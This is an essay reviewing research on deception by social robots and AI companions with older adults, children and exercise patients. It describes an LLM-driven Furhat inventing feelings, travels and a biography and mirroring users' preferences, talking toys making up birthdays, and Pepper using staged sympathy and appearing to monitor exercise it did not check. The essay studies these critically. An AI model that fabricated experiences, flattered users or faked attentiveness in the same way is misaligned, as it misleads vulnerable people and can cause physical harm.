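If designers knew which cue causes which belief, they could, for example, remove the heartbeat and keep the fur. The review cannot establish this. JustoCat combined fur, a cat's shape, a purr and apparent breathing, and the carers drew attention to these features by asking participants whether it was smooth, breathing or purring. Any of these features, or the carers' questions, could have produced the belief that it was a real cat. Wang and colleagues accept that their links between cues and beliefs are mostly hypotheses, and call for experiments that vary the cues. A researcher could, for instance, give everyone the same robot cat with the same introduction and switch on the breathing for only half the participants.

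Framing, or how carers, teachers or researchers describe a robot to its user, is a further complication. Only seven of the 26 studies described how anyone introduced the robot. In four, staff or researchers identified it as a robot, and in one they treated it as a human baby. In the other two they left its nature open, though not always consistently. In one of these, by Marchetti and colleagues, staff introduced a hard-shelled robot called Sanne as a floor cleaner on seven occasions, as a cat on six and as "it" on five. One resident ordered Sanne about, then called herself "Mama" and asked it to come closer. It is hard to tell how Sanne's design affected her behaviour without knowing what staff had just told her.

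Thirteen studies described what staff said while people were using the robot. In five, staff kept up the illusion that the robot was alive, for example by telling people that PARO was saying hello. In eight, staff accurately explained what the robot was. Some studies reported both, so the same participants may have heard both kinds of description.

None of the 26 studies reported a debriefing, in which researchers explain the robot at the end and ask participants what they had thought. The researchers may have held debriefings without reporting them, but the papers still lack one of the simplest kinds of evidence about whether participants were mistaken about the robot or were playing along.

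### Telling a mistake from a game

People without dementia also call robots "he", worry about them and guess at their moods, so none of these responses proves that someone has a false belief. Wang and colleagues found that existing definitions did not settle which cases counted as deception. They proposed their own definition, based on dual-process theory, which distinguishes two types of thinking. Type 1 is fast and unconscious and relies on surface signs, as when someone takes a robot for a cat because it purrs. Type 2 is slow and deliberate and can check that first judgement, for example by recognising from the battery compartment that the cat is a machine.

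On this view, a purring robot can give almost anyone the first impression that it is alive, but it deceives only people whose slower reasoning doesn't correct that impression. In a study by Pu and colleagues, some people with mild dementia knew that PARO was a robot but chose to regard it as a real seal. They were suspending disbelief, so under this definition they were not deceived.

Whether a robot deceives someone therefore depends on that person's state of mind at the time. The same robot cat can deceive a resident in the evening and not the next morning, which fits what happened with JustoCat. So nobody can certify a robot as free of deception by inspecting only the robot.

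Slow reasoning does not always help, either. The woman who asked whether the robot cat was injured seems to have reasoned quite well: cats jump, this one never did, so something was probably wrong with it. Her mistake was assuming that it was a cat. Wang and colleagues allow for this when they say that Type 2 thinking can also rationalise a first impression. A thoughtful remark about a robot is therefore not evidence that the person has realised it is not alive.

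The most direct way to find out what someone believes is to ask them. Many people with mild dementia can describe their own experiences, but Wang and colleagues found that most of the studies relied on carers' and researchers' interpretations. Asking once is not enough, though, because the answer may depend on the time of day. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) describes "sundowning", in which confusion and anxiety increase later in the day. A researcher who visits only in the mornings could conclude that a resident is playing along when she is sincerely mistaken every evening.

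If a person cannot reliably say whether she believes a robot is alive or is only playing along, observers have to rely on her behaviour. Stroking and cooing are consistent with both. Joking about what the robot is gives better evidence of play, as when a resident lamented that a robot cat had two broken legs and added, "Good job it's not real!" A person who is playing can usually stop when the situation becomes unpleasant, so continued distress over a meowing robot cat suggests that she believes it needs something. Giving the robot food that she wants herself suggests the same. These rules of thumb are untested, and a person may be half-convinced.

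In a study by Inoue and colleagues, a woman with dementia asked her son or daughter whether the robot PARO was a seal. They asked her where she thought it came from, and she guessed "maybe somewhere cold". Her question suggests that she had doubts and was trying to resolve them. She didn't get a direct answer, so her guess does not show what she would have believed if she had.

A carer could tell the patient that the robot is a machine and watch the reaction, but Redmalm points out in *Robot Dilemmas* that correcting a false belief about a robot can work against the robot's purpose and call the patient's competence into question. Both lying and telling the truth can therefore damage the relationship between carer and patient. The carer would also learn only what the patient thinks at that moment.

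### Companions that claim feelings and a past

People have to imagine what a robot pet is thinking, but a talking companion can state feelings and memories. Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues observed this in *Between reality and delusion* (2025) with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. They connected it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 and tested it with 34 Swedish-speaking older adults, six in a first study and 28 in a second.

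Furhat's prompt contained a persona and the conversation so far, and ended with Furhat's name and a colon for the language model to continue from. Language models learn from text written by people, who have bodies, hobbies and holidays. When someone in that text says they love nature, the other person often replies that they do too, so Furhat said "I love nature too". It also claimed to love swimming in the sea and to like books by Nobel prize winners, and said it would definitely try to visit Africa one day.

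Winkle and colleagues scripted the robot Pepper to claim that it shared people's preferences about exercise. In a study by Irfan and colleagues, the robot Furhat ran on GPT-3.5, which produced similar claims unprompted. Furhat rarely expressed a preference that differed from the user's, and the claims were so frequent that the researchers gave them their own category, "mirroring".

The memory system could then make an invented remark a lasting part of Furhat's biography. After each conversation in the first study, the program had the model summarise its information about Furhat, then stored the summary and added it to the prompt for later users. If Furhat had told one person that it loved swimming, the prompt for the next person would present this as an established fact. Furhat also began to ask people about topics from earlier users' conversations. Irfan and colleagues removed this feature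 for the second study, to keep the robot consistent and protect privacy.

Developers can train a model to avoid such claims. By the time of the second study, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which often began its answers by stating that, as an artificial intelligence, it had no feelings or preferences. Irfan and colleagues decided not to use ChatGPT because these disclaimers would make a companion's conversation less natural. They write that they did not intend people to think the robot was human, and in the first study it introduced itself as a companion robot. But their new prompt for the second study described an empathetic friend called Linda who "talks about her own experiences". A robot has very few experiences that friends would talk about, so this instruction encourages the model to invent some.

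The change was partly a response to users who knew they were talking to a robot and still wanted it to have tastes and opinions. In the first study, Furhat sometimes replied truthfully that it had no favourite book or film, and one woman complained that "then the conversation gets weird". A man was disappointed that it did not say what jazz it liked. Another woman said she needed someone who had read a few thousand books to have an interesting conversation about a Nobel laureate, and that she would be very annoyed to have "such an idiot robot" at home.

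Four of the six participants asked Furhat about itself. One asked whether it was healthy, and another asked where it went when it was out in nature. A third, after hearing about its interest in Africa, asked about its last trip. Irfan and colleagues count such questions as anthropomorphism, but some may just have been polite. The woman who asked about its health also thought a companion should ask people how they feel and whether they slept well. Another participant reminded herself during her interview that "you have to remember it's a robot". The study shows that people follow up on a robot's false claims in conversation, but it doesn't show that they believe them.

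Freire and colleagues argue that coherent, emotional language can give people the impression of someone who understands and feels, even when they know that a computer wrote it. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia", after pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds. Their argument concerns language models in general, and they did not test it on robots. If they are right, an introduction such as "I am Furhat, the personalized companion robot" gives only limited protection against this impression.

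Furhat smiled and raised its eyebrows at random while people spoke, because the software did not analyse their speech until they had finished, so it could smile during a sad story. In the first study, the robot took two or three seconds to reply, and people often started talking again. In the second, it looked away while the model was preparing a reply, to show that it was "thinking". This is more honest than Sætra's example of a robot that pretends to puzzle over a question it could answer at once, because Furhat's delay was real.

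The participants met Furhat in 2022 and 2023, and its language model is now several generations old. Furhat once gave the same reply about swimming in the sea 12 times in a row, until an experimenter restarted it. Current models are much less likely to get stuck this way, which makes them better companions but also means that users are less often reminded they are talking to a machine.

More accurate memory could strengthen the effect of mirroring. Kubota and colleagues warn that a robot that learns the likes and dislikes of a person with dementia might come to resemble a "perfect companion" that the person prefers to human company. They also suggest that a robot with a trusted carer's face or voice could cause "Turing deceptions", in which someone believes that a robot is human. They present both as possible risks and do not measure how often either happens.

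### An expressive robot in two retirement villages

Cognitively healthy older adults should be harder to mislead, and they can say what they think. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a robot's displays of emotion deceived them or made them attached to it. The researchers recruited 17 residents of two retirement villages and analysed the results of 14, aged 61 to 90. Each participant had eight sessions over four weeks with a Pepper robot, which talked for five to eight minutes per session about the wonders of the ancient and modern world.

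Ten participants had four sessions with an emotive Pepper and four with a neutral one, and about half of them started with the emotive version. The other four participants were a control group and met only the neutral version. When the topic was happy, the emotive Pepper spoke faster and at a higher pitch, raised its chin and made larger arm movements. It did the reverse for sad topics. The researchers deliberately kept these displays mild. Because speech recognition was not reliable enough, an experimenter in the next room or behind the participant prompted the robot to continue.

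van Maris and colleagues did not ask during the sessions whether people believed that Pepper had emotions. They regarded deception as a subjective response that is best measured indirectly, and used questionnaires about acceptance of the robot and perceptions of it. Higher ratings of its intelligence or social presence, for example, might mean that its emotive behaviour had deceived people. A separate questionnaire of nine statements, adapted from research on people's attachment to objects, measured attachment to Pepper.

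Only one of the 13 acceptance and perception scales showed an overall difference between the groups. People who had met both the emotive and neutral versions of Pepper saw it as more of a social presence than the control group did (p = 0.046). This is weak evidence because, if the scales were independent, chance would produce at least one result below 0.05 about half the time (1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49). In a more direct test, which compared the same ten people's ratings after the emotive and neutral sessions, no scale differed significantly. The four people in the control group may have been less inclined to see robots as social to begin with.

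Attachment to Pepper was mostly low or medium and did not grow over the four weeks. Two people scored high throughout. Both had met the emotive robot, but so had ten of the 14 participants. People who were more attached tended to see Pepper as more humanlike (r = 0.66). This correlation does not show which came first, and a lonely or sociable temperament could lead to both.

In a final interview, the researchers defined emotional deception as a display of emotion that may give users a wrong idea of the robot's abilities, and asked participants whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three said yes but found the deception acceptable, because without emotions the robot would have been too machinelike to enjoy. One explained that Pepper "showed some form of emotions". That answer applies the definition correctly, but the speaker may never have believed the emotions were real. Most of the others said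 they had seen Pepper as a machine or a tool throughout.

The results are reassuring about a mildly expressive robot that gives short talks to people in good cognitive health, but they are much weaker evidence about companionship. The participants spent about an hour at most with Pepper, their conversation with it followed a fixed script, and 13 of the 14 were married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely. With so few people, the study could also have missed a small or moderate effect.

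Their view of Pepper as a machine is not unusual. Li and Xu (2026) note in *Reflecting, Evoking, and Reshaping Connection* that users often regard social robots as machines or "little more than toys", despite advances in what the robots can do. Researchers are now putting companions with language models into older people's homes, where conversations can be longer and more personal. Satake (2026) combined home use with focus groups in Britain and Japan in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*. The study focused on whether older people found such a robot acceptable rather than on what they believed about it.

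### Whether people would accept being deceived

A person with severe dementia may not be able to say whether she minds being deceived, so one alternative is to ask people beforehand. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) surveyed American adults in June 2020 and analysed 825 responses, from people with an average age of 64. They showed respondents pictures of ElliQ and another talking companion, GenieConnect, then asked them to imagine having dementia and say how comfortable they would be with their main carer "letting you believe that an artificial companion is a real human".

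About 69 per cent said they would be uncomfortable, including 44 per cent who would be very uncomfortable. Discomfort was more common among people aged 65 and over (73 per cent) than among younger respondents (64 per cent). Women were less comfortable than men, after allowing for other differences, and people highly confident with computers were more comfortable than those who were not. People who reported memory problems, about a quarter of the sample, did not differ significantly from the rest.

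Respondents also doubted that the robots would relieve loneliness, the benefit that might justify the deception. Only 31 per cent, and 24 per cent of those aged 65 and over, thought a talking companion would probably or definitely make them feel less lonely if they were lonely. These were predictions by people who had seen pictures of the robots, and experience with one might change their minds.

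The sample was about 95 per cent white, three-quarters had a college degree, and all belonged to a panel that regularly answers online surveys about health and technology, so other groups may feel differently. The answers also have limited relevance to most current robots, because Berridge and colleagues asked about mistaking a machine for a human being. Sætra calls this full deception, and it is unlikely with a tabletop device like ElliQ. The mistakes in the dementia studies more often involved robot animals. Someone could object to mistaking a robot for a person but not to mistaking one for a cat, or could know that ElliQ is a machine and still object to its pretending to care.

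## Children, robot teachers and talking toys

A child who talks to a robot may wrongly believe that it is a friend who cares about her, that it knows what it is talking about, or that it is learning from what she teaches it. These beliefs have different causes, and children do not outgrow them all equally. Teenagers are less likely than younger children to think that a robot has feelings, for example, but in one experiment high-school students usually changed their answers when a robot disagreed with them.

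### A robot that says it is scared

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) studied what children believe about a robot that behaves like a friend. Ninety children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, spent about 15 minutes with the humanoid Robovie. A hidden operator controlled it, because no robot at the time could have managed the session alone. Robovie shook hands, showed the child an aquarium, said it had long been interested in coral and asked for help moving a ball. After a guessing game it asked for a hug, and 94 per cent of the children hugged it.

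During the next round of the game, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not finished its turn. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said, "That hurts my feelings," and added that it was scared of being alone in the dark, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway. Another experimenter then interviewed the child for 50 minutes. The table shows the percentage of children at each age who gave the answer shown.

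| Question and answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Robovie have feelings? Yes | 67 | 70 | 43 |
| Can Robovie be sad? Yes | 70 | 73 | 46 |
| Can Robovie be your friend? Yes | 83 | 87 | 60 |
| Might you go to Robovie for comfort if you were sad? Yes | 53 | 60 | 52 |
| Could you trust Robovie with a secret? Yes | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Was it all right to put Robovie in the closet? No | 57 | 70 | 37 |

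The 12-year-olds were no more sceptical than the 9-year-olds on any of these questions. The 15-year-olds were more sceptical about Robovie's feelings, but about half of them still thought they might go to it for comfort. At least five of the 30 said it could be their friend but did not clearly say it had feelings. Teenagers may therefore want a robot's company without being mistaken about what it feels, as some adults do.

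Only 14 per cent of the children said that Robovie was alive, while 48 per cent said it was not and 38 per cent put it somewhere in between or in neither category. One child called it "half living, half not". Sorell and Draper's definition of deception requires someone to take a robot for a real human or animal, so most of these children would not count as deceived. Many would count as deceived under Sharkey and Sharkey's definition, because they believed that the robot had feelings.

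The children's moral views were just as mixed. All of them thought it fine to put a broom in a closet, 98 per cent objected to doing this to a person, and 54 per cent objected to doing it to Robovie. Yet only 14 per cent said that nobody could own Robovie, and 11 per cent that nobody could sell it. Objecting to harm is weak evidence of moral concern, because a child may refuse to throw a robot away simply because it is expensive, as Kahn and colleagues point out about earlier research on the robot dog AIBO. They therefore applied a stricter test, in which a child had to object to the closet, give a reason based on fairness or welfare, and still object if people in another country did this all the time. For Robovie, 31 per cent passed, compared with 74 per cent for a person.

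The study shows what children concluded after a robot had told them that it was hurt and frightened. No comparison group saw Robovie go into the closet quietly, so we can't tell how much those lines contributed to the children's beliefs. Most children were also mistaken about how the robot worked. When the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81 per cent said that this child was wrong. Most children called Robovie intelligent, but some of the intelligence they had seen was the operator's. Language models can now produce much of this conversation without an operator, which makes the experiment more relevant to products than it was in 2012.

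An adult's description of a robot can make it more appealing to a child as a friend, even if the child never meets it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 95 children aged 6 to 9 pictures of four NAO robots that differed only in colour. The researchers described one as able to think and remember, one as able to feel happy, sad or loving, one as able to feel hungry, tired or ill, and the fourth as unable to do any of the things that children can do. The children rated how much they would like to be friends with each robot on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth averaged 1.19, and the others averaged between 2.17 and 2.38.

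The type of mind made little difference to friendship, and children found a robot that could get sick almost as attractive as one that could love. Part of the gap may come from the fourth description, which listed everything the robot could not do and might put off any child. The result still matters for teachers and toy makers, because they often introduce a robot with a sentence or two about what it likes and feels.

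### Toys with birthdays and favourite numbers

Several companies now sell soft toys that use a language model to talk. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues gave three of these toys to eight children aged 6 to 11 over two sessions in October 2025 (*Toys that listen, talk, and play*, 2026). The toys were Curio's Grem, Grok and Gabbo. Grok is a rocket character, and Curio advertises Grem as a warm-hearted, wise companion.

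The children first asked the toys questions they might ask a new classmate, and the toys answered most of them. Grok gave its birthday as 28 August and proposed a "mini rocket party". When a toy said that its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and a girl called Ivy hugged it. The toys also named one another as friends, so a boy called Joon asked when the friends' birthdays were. Ivy was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to the children at any time.

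Each invented detail gave the children a reason to ask for another, much as Furhat's remarks about Africa led an older adult to ask about the robot's last trip. The toys did admit some limits. Grem accurately told Ivy that it could not swim, but it also made up a wish, saying it would love to swim at a beautiful beach.

The toys were less convincing when they did not respond as the children wanted. A boy called Elias told Grok to "go to bed", but it kept suggesting things to do, because the command that switched it off was "go to sleep". He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Other children shook a silent toy, banged it on the head and told it to wake up. When a toy answered requests for music by referring children to Curio's app, two boys called this "advertising".

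They also tested the toys. Joon and another boy, Logan, set harder and harder sums, and Joon cheered when the toy could not answer. Logan found the right answers strange too, saying "it's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". Elias told Grok that he was in college and it was in pre-K, and Grok cheerfully accepted this. Some children went on to call the toys ugly and dumb, and Joon repeatedly said that he wanted to kill Grok, which misheard him and talked about rocks. The toys responded to insults with friendliness or an apology. Dangol and colleagues worry that this teaches children that such behaviour has no consequences.

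When the toys failed in these ways, the children treated them partly as machines and partly as people. Elias called Grok "fake", but saying that a toy will not listen treats it as someone who could have listened. The children showed the same mixture when they finished comic strips about imagined problems. In one strip, a toy repeats a child's secret to the family. Elias drew himself getting angry and throwing the toy in the bin, while Ivy thought it should apologise and decided to tell it no more secrets. Joon drew Grok in water as a punishment for not working.

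A sample of eight children is too small to show how common any of this is. The children also belonged to a standing group that helps researchers design technology, so they were used to criticising it in front of adults. Two sessions are too short to show whether a child becomes attached to a toy or gets bored with it.

Independent evaluations of toys on sale, cited by Dangol and colleagues, found that safeguards can weaken during long conversations and that some toys encourage a child to carry on when they should let the child stop. A toy that keeps talking after a goodbye may seem to want the child's company. A child cannot tell whether the cause is a design meant to prolong play or, as with "go to bed", a program that recognises only one phrase. Elias took it for bad listening, not affection, but a lonelier child, or one with a more tactful toy, might have taken it differently. Parents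 seem aware of the risk. In surveys by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families on media, many were open to AI toys for learning but wary of toys that present themselves as companions.

### How age changes what children believe

More studies have compared age groups for chatbots than for talking toys. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of people under 18 who used chatbots based on language models. It sorts the findings by the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of development, which it puts at roughly ages 2 to 7, 7 to 11, and 12 and over.

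Children in all three groups treated chatbots as friends, teachers or even parents, and asked them about their preferences. Some explained a chatbot's silence by saying it was tired, scared or dead. Only children in the two older groups understood a chatbot's disclaimers, such as a reply that begins "As an AI language model". Romantic attachment appeared only among adolescents.

In eight of the studies, children held two views of the chatbot at once. A child might say that people had programmed the chatbot and then ask whether it was happy. Jayathilake and Ma call this "dual consciousness". They interpret it as suspension of disbelief and regard it as protective, because the child remains partly aware that the chatbot is a machine.

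The age boundaries are less certain than the review suggests. Few of the studies included children under six, so researchers may not have looked for the responses that are missing from the youngest group. A study that covered several stages counted towards each of them. The findings on romantic attachment and deliberate abuse each come from a single study. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that deliberate abuse occurs only in adolescence, but the children who insulted and threatened the Curio toys were 11 or younger. The review also places enriching conversations in middle childhood and adolescence in one passage, but only in adolescence in another.

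In ten studies, children attributed human qualities to characters that looked nothing like people, including a tree, an emu and a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma infer that coherent conversation is enough to produce the effect. If they are right and the finding also applies to robots, giving a talking toy a plain or mechanical body would do little to stop a child from seeing it as a friend.

### Going along with a robot's wrong answer

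A robot teacher has to seem knowledgeable, and adults often help it do so. During Robovie's aquarium tour, the experimenter disagreed with the robot about where a coral came from, then conceded that it was right. The children did not know the exchange was scripted. A language model can sound confident without such help because it can state false answers as fluently as true ones.

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would go along with robots that were obviously wrong. It adapted a 1950s experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Participants saw a line on a screen and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. Three NAO robots answered first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer.

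Sixty adults took part, 20 alone, 20 with the robots and 20 with three people who gave the same answers as the robots. The adults made significantly more mistakes after hearing wrong answers from people, but not after hearing them from robots. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. According to the University of Plymouth, where some of the researchers worked, children scored 87 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the robots. Children with the robots made only one or two more mistakes each on average, but 74 per cent of their wrong answers matched the robots'. The children did no worse in the six rounds in which the robots were right, so the robots were not merely distracting them.

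This result does not show that the children believed the robots. Asch's task is deliberately easy, so people who give a wrong answer are probably trying to fit in, which psychologists call normative conformity. In informational conformity, people follow others because they are unsure and think the others know better. Vollmer and colleagues did not ask the children what they thought the robots could see. The children may also have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who called the robots by name, made eye contact with them and wrote down their answers. A robot in a classroom would have similar backing from the school.

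The study also had no group of children who answered after other children, so it cannot show whether robots influence children more or less than classmates do. The adults' resistance may not hold in other settings. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites a study titled "Adults still can't resist: A social robot can induce normative conformity".

In the debriefing, the researchers told the children that the robots had been trying to "trick" them, although the robots were following a script. This corrected the children's view of the answers but encouraged them to think the robots had intentions.

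### When children stop trusting a robot

Children notice when a robot makes mistakes, at least if they already know the right answer. In a typical experiment, a robot or a person names familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, then names an object the child has never seen, and researchers record whether the child accepts the new name. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, ran this kind of experiment with 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. At every age, the children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. Older children also trusted an inaccurate robot about as much as an inaccurate person, but younger children trusted the inaccurate person more.

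Other studies fit this pattern. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarises a study in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot over an incompetent human, while three-year-olds had no preference. The results were similar whether the robot looked like a person or a truck. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a person. The children favoured whichever had been right before, but tended to favour the robot when both had been right.

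*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a robot or a human partner. The partner gave a run of right answers and then a run of wrong ones. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children or the adults did, and became even more sceptical after the mistakes.

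Children of about seven distrusted a mistaken robot in a trust experiment but repeated robots' mistakes in the line task. In the trust experiments, the child had watched a single partner make mistakes and could use that record to decide what to believe. In the line task, three robots agreed with each other, an adult treated their answers as normal, and the child had to speak last, so even children who knew the robots were wrong may not have wanted to say so.

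A robot teacher poses a harder problem when the pupil cannot check its answer. In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), high-school students answered true-or-false questions, heard a robot argue for an answer and then gave a final answer. The robot disagreed with a student's first answer 139 times, and the student switched to the robot's answer in 117 of these cases. The robot was wrong in 34 of those 117. Students were more likely to follow it on difficult questions.

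In the other 83 cases, about 70 per cent of the switches, the robot was right and the student's final answer improved. Taking advice on a hard question is sensible if the adviser is usually right, but these students could not easily tell good arguments from bad ones. Those with more experience of language models such as ChatGPT were more likely to follow the robot, even when it was wrong, so using a language model often evidently does not teach people how it works.

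Children do not always assume that a robot that seems kind is also knowledgeable. In a later experiment by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, children trusted a robot with emotions less than one that could think when the question was about facts. Children began to judge the two robots differently between the ages of seven and eight, so younger children may be less likely to separate a friendly robot from a well-informed one.

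Teaching children that AI makes mistakes may not be enough either. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that children who knew chatbots can make things up still designed their own to sound highly confident. Some middle-school pupils built a "FakeGPT" that gave wrong answers on purpose and called it trustworthy because it did what they had designed it to do. This evidence concerns chatbots, but pupils could likewise trust a robot tutor because it works reliably and overlook whether its answers are true.

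### Robots that pretend to need teaching

A teachable robot plays a pupil who knows less than the child. It gets a word or a sum wrong on purpose, the child corrects it, and then it gets the answer right. Explaining something is meant to help the child learn it, and a child who struggles in class may enjoy being the one who knows the answer. *Calling for Backup* (2026), a paper on how children deal with repeated communication failures by a robot, cites classroom field experiments in which children taught a "care-receiving" robot to improve their own vocabulary.

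If the robot already has the answer in its program, it misleads the child by concealing what it can do, as Sætra's puzzled robot does, and by giving the impression that the child's lesson changed it. In a scripted session, the robot is programmed to improve at a set moment.

A child who learns new words by teaching them to a robot that pretends not to know them might have learned just as much without the pretence. The child has also practised the words, said them aloud and taken responsibility for a pupil's progress, and any of these might help. To test whether the pretence matters, researchers could give every child the same lesson but tell half of them that the robot already knows the words and is only playing a pupil. If both groups learned equally well, there would be no educational reason to mislead children. This result is quite possible, since children happily play school with dolls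 that cannot learn.

Planned mistakes also work only if children correct them, and many do not. Robovie complimented each child on their orange shoes, although the shoes were another colour. Every child remembered the mistake afterwards, but 58 per cent had said nothing at the time. When asked why, 37 per cent said they had wanted to be polite or had found the situation awkward. One child said they had only just met Robovie and did not want to "embarrass him". Another 18 per cent thought Robovie had seen the colour wrongly, and 8 per cent saw no point in correcting it.

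Belief in the robot's feelings could therefore get in the way of teaching it. But the children had little reason to correct Robovie, because it had just acted as an expert guide and nobody had asked them to check what it said. With a teachable robot, checking is the child's job from the start. Children were much readier to object in *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-six children aged 7 to 9 designed talking versions of their own toys in ToyTalk, a program that ran on a screen and not in a robot. When a character said something that did not fit the child's idea of it, the child typically corrected it, persisted and tested it again.

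Few of the children who corrected the toy in conversation went back to change the character's settings. Such a correction may improve the next reply, but changing the character lastingly required editing its saved description. The children were correcting the toy as they would correct a person, who might be expected to remember. In the study of Curio toys, Ivy imagined something similar when she finished a comic about a toy that retold a story wrongly. In her ending, she kept prompting the toy until it got the story right.

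Talking toys can appear to learn even if nobody planned the pretence. A toy that stores corrections and uses them later does learn in a limited sense, and a teachable robot could do the same. It could start without the week's vocabulary and add only the words the child teaches it. The setup would be somewhat artificial, because a developer could have loaded the whole list in a minute, but the robot would be telling the truth when it said it did not know a word.

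Some educators use deception to make children more critical. ToyTalk lets a teacher insert factual errors into selected replies for pupils to catch. In *Promoting Children's Critical Thinking Towards Robotics through Robot Deception*, Lupetti and Van Mechelen (2022) used a more elaborate deception with a class of twenty 8- and 9-year-olds in Turin. An educator told the children that she had found a small robot called Shybo at the edge of the school garden and that it needed to get home. The children examined the robot, guessed what it could do and tested their guesses.

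The children disagreed at length about what Shybo was and what it could do. Lupetti and Van Mechelen argue that designers should exaggerate a robot's apparent personality and intentions until these become an obvious subject for debate. They worked with only one class, so they could not compare the false story with an honest introduction. The children might have argued just as well about Shybo's abilities if the educator had said she had brought it with her that morning.

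## Staged empathy and unreliable feedback from robot coaches

An exercise coach has to persuade people to do something tedious or painful and tell them whether they are doing it properly. A robot can persuade people by pretending to care about them, which often works and may do them no physical harm. It can also praise their movements without having measured them, which is more dangerous because a patient who wrongly thinks the robot is checking his movements could injure himself.

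### How much staged goodwill adds

The best evidence on persuasion comes from the laboratory experiment in which 92 people exercised with the robot Pepper. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues report the full results in *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*. The exercise was a wrist turn used to treat tennis elbow, and only people without wrist problems could take part. Pepper first asked each participant three questions, on topics that depended on the participant's group. It then gave everyone the same instructions and encouragement.

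| Group | What Pepper talked about first | Average repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Its height and weight, transport in Bristol, the weather | 15.1 |
| Expertise | Its programming by physiotherapists, facts about tennis elbow | 19.5 |
| Goodwill | How the person felt about the session, with a sympathetic reply | 24.9 |
| Similarity | Exercise preferences, which always matched the person's own | 25.3 |

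A few lines of invented sympathy or agreement therefore raised the amount of exercise by about two-thirds. The true effect may be larger, because Pepper ended any session that reached 30 repetitions. The expertise group fell in between and did not differ significantly from any other group.

In the questionnaires, though, the four groups gave Pepper similar ratings for likeability, trustworthiness and goodwill, and people who rated it highly did not exercise more. About half of those who had heard the goodwill or similarity lines said they were not very genuine or not genuine at all. Winkle and colleagues suggest that the lines may have worked without changing what people consciously thought of the robot. They also suggest that the questionnaire, designed for rating people, may not work well for robots. If the lines did work unconsciously, people can recognize that a robot's warmth isn't genuine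 and still respond to it, which is close to what Sætra calls partial deception.

Most participants were under 45, and each had only one session. A patient who hears "I'm pleased to meet you" from the same robot every morning for two months may stop responding to it.

### Objections to monitoring that did not happen

After the session described in their 2021 paper, Winkle and colleagues explained to participants why some people might call Pepper's behaviour deceptive, then asked whether they agreed and whether the behaviour was acceptable. Most said either that it was not deceptive or that it was deceptive but acceptable. Only 3 of the 52 people in the goodwill and similarity groups found it unacceptable.

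Many participants reasoned that a robot obviously has no feelings and only follows its program. Others pointed out that human therapists also ask how people are without necessarily wanting to know. One participant knew that Pepper did not care, but added that "when he said it it did kind of feel genuine".

Winkle and colleagues defined deception as the intentional use of social cues that suggest the robot is emotionally invested in the user. In the interviews, however, several participants thought it deceptive for Pepper to comment on exercise it was not really monitoring. One who had called the robot deceptive and unacceptable complained that "when I do the exercise wrong you don't tell me it's wrong", and concluded that it did not have their best interests at heart. Another said a real doctor might notice a patient wincing. The few who rejected the friendly behaviour altogether said it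 was wrong to put on such a show and then do so little to check the exercise.

The researchers wanted Pepper to look attentive. A hidden operator counted the repetitions, and software triggered encouragement after repetitions 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15. Encouragement came more often at the start so that participants would feel sure of their technique and believe that the robot was watching. After repetitions 20 and 25, Pepper moved its head silently to suggest that it was still active. The count was accurate as far as anyone knows, and the operator had a procedure for incorrect movements. But counting repetitions does not assess technique, and at least one person noticed mistakes that Pepper did not mention.

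Designers have a reason to make a robot coach look attentive even when it is not. Winkle and colleagues describe a pilot study by Gockley and Matarić in which people did more of a stroke rehabilitation exercise when they thought the robot was more engaged. Apparent attention, like sympathy, can motivate people, but it also suggests that the robot can follow what a patient is doing, and the patient may rely on that.

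The low number of objections is weak evidence of how many people Pepper misled, because someone who fully believed that it was checking their wrist would have had no reason to call it deceptive. The participants were also healthy adults with nothing at stake. A person recovering from a stroke, who needs the exercise to work, might be more trusting or much less forgiving.

### A coach that admits it is a machine

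For their second study, Winkle and colleagues rewrote Pepper's lines to make them less deceptive, partly following BS 8611, a standard on robot ethics. They showed 121 people three online videos in which Pepper coached an actor playing a patient with arthritis. Only the robot's dialogue differed between the videos.

The higher-risk version combined the goodwill and similarity lines from the first experiment. (The review by Esposito and colleagues mistakenly treats the goodwill group as the higher-risk version and the similarity group as the lower-risk one.) The lower-risk version mentioned that people had built and programmed it. It talked about other people's difficulties with exercise instead of claiming to sympathise, and said the patient's therapist would be impressed instead of saying it was pleased. The control version led the exercises without social talk. Participants rated each version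 on scales from 1 to 5.

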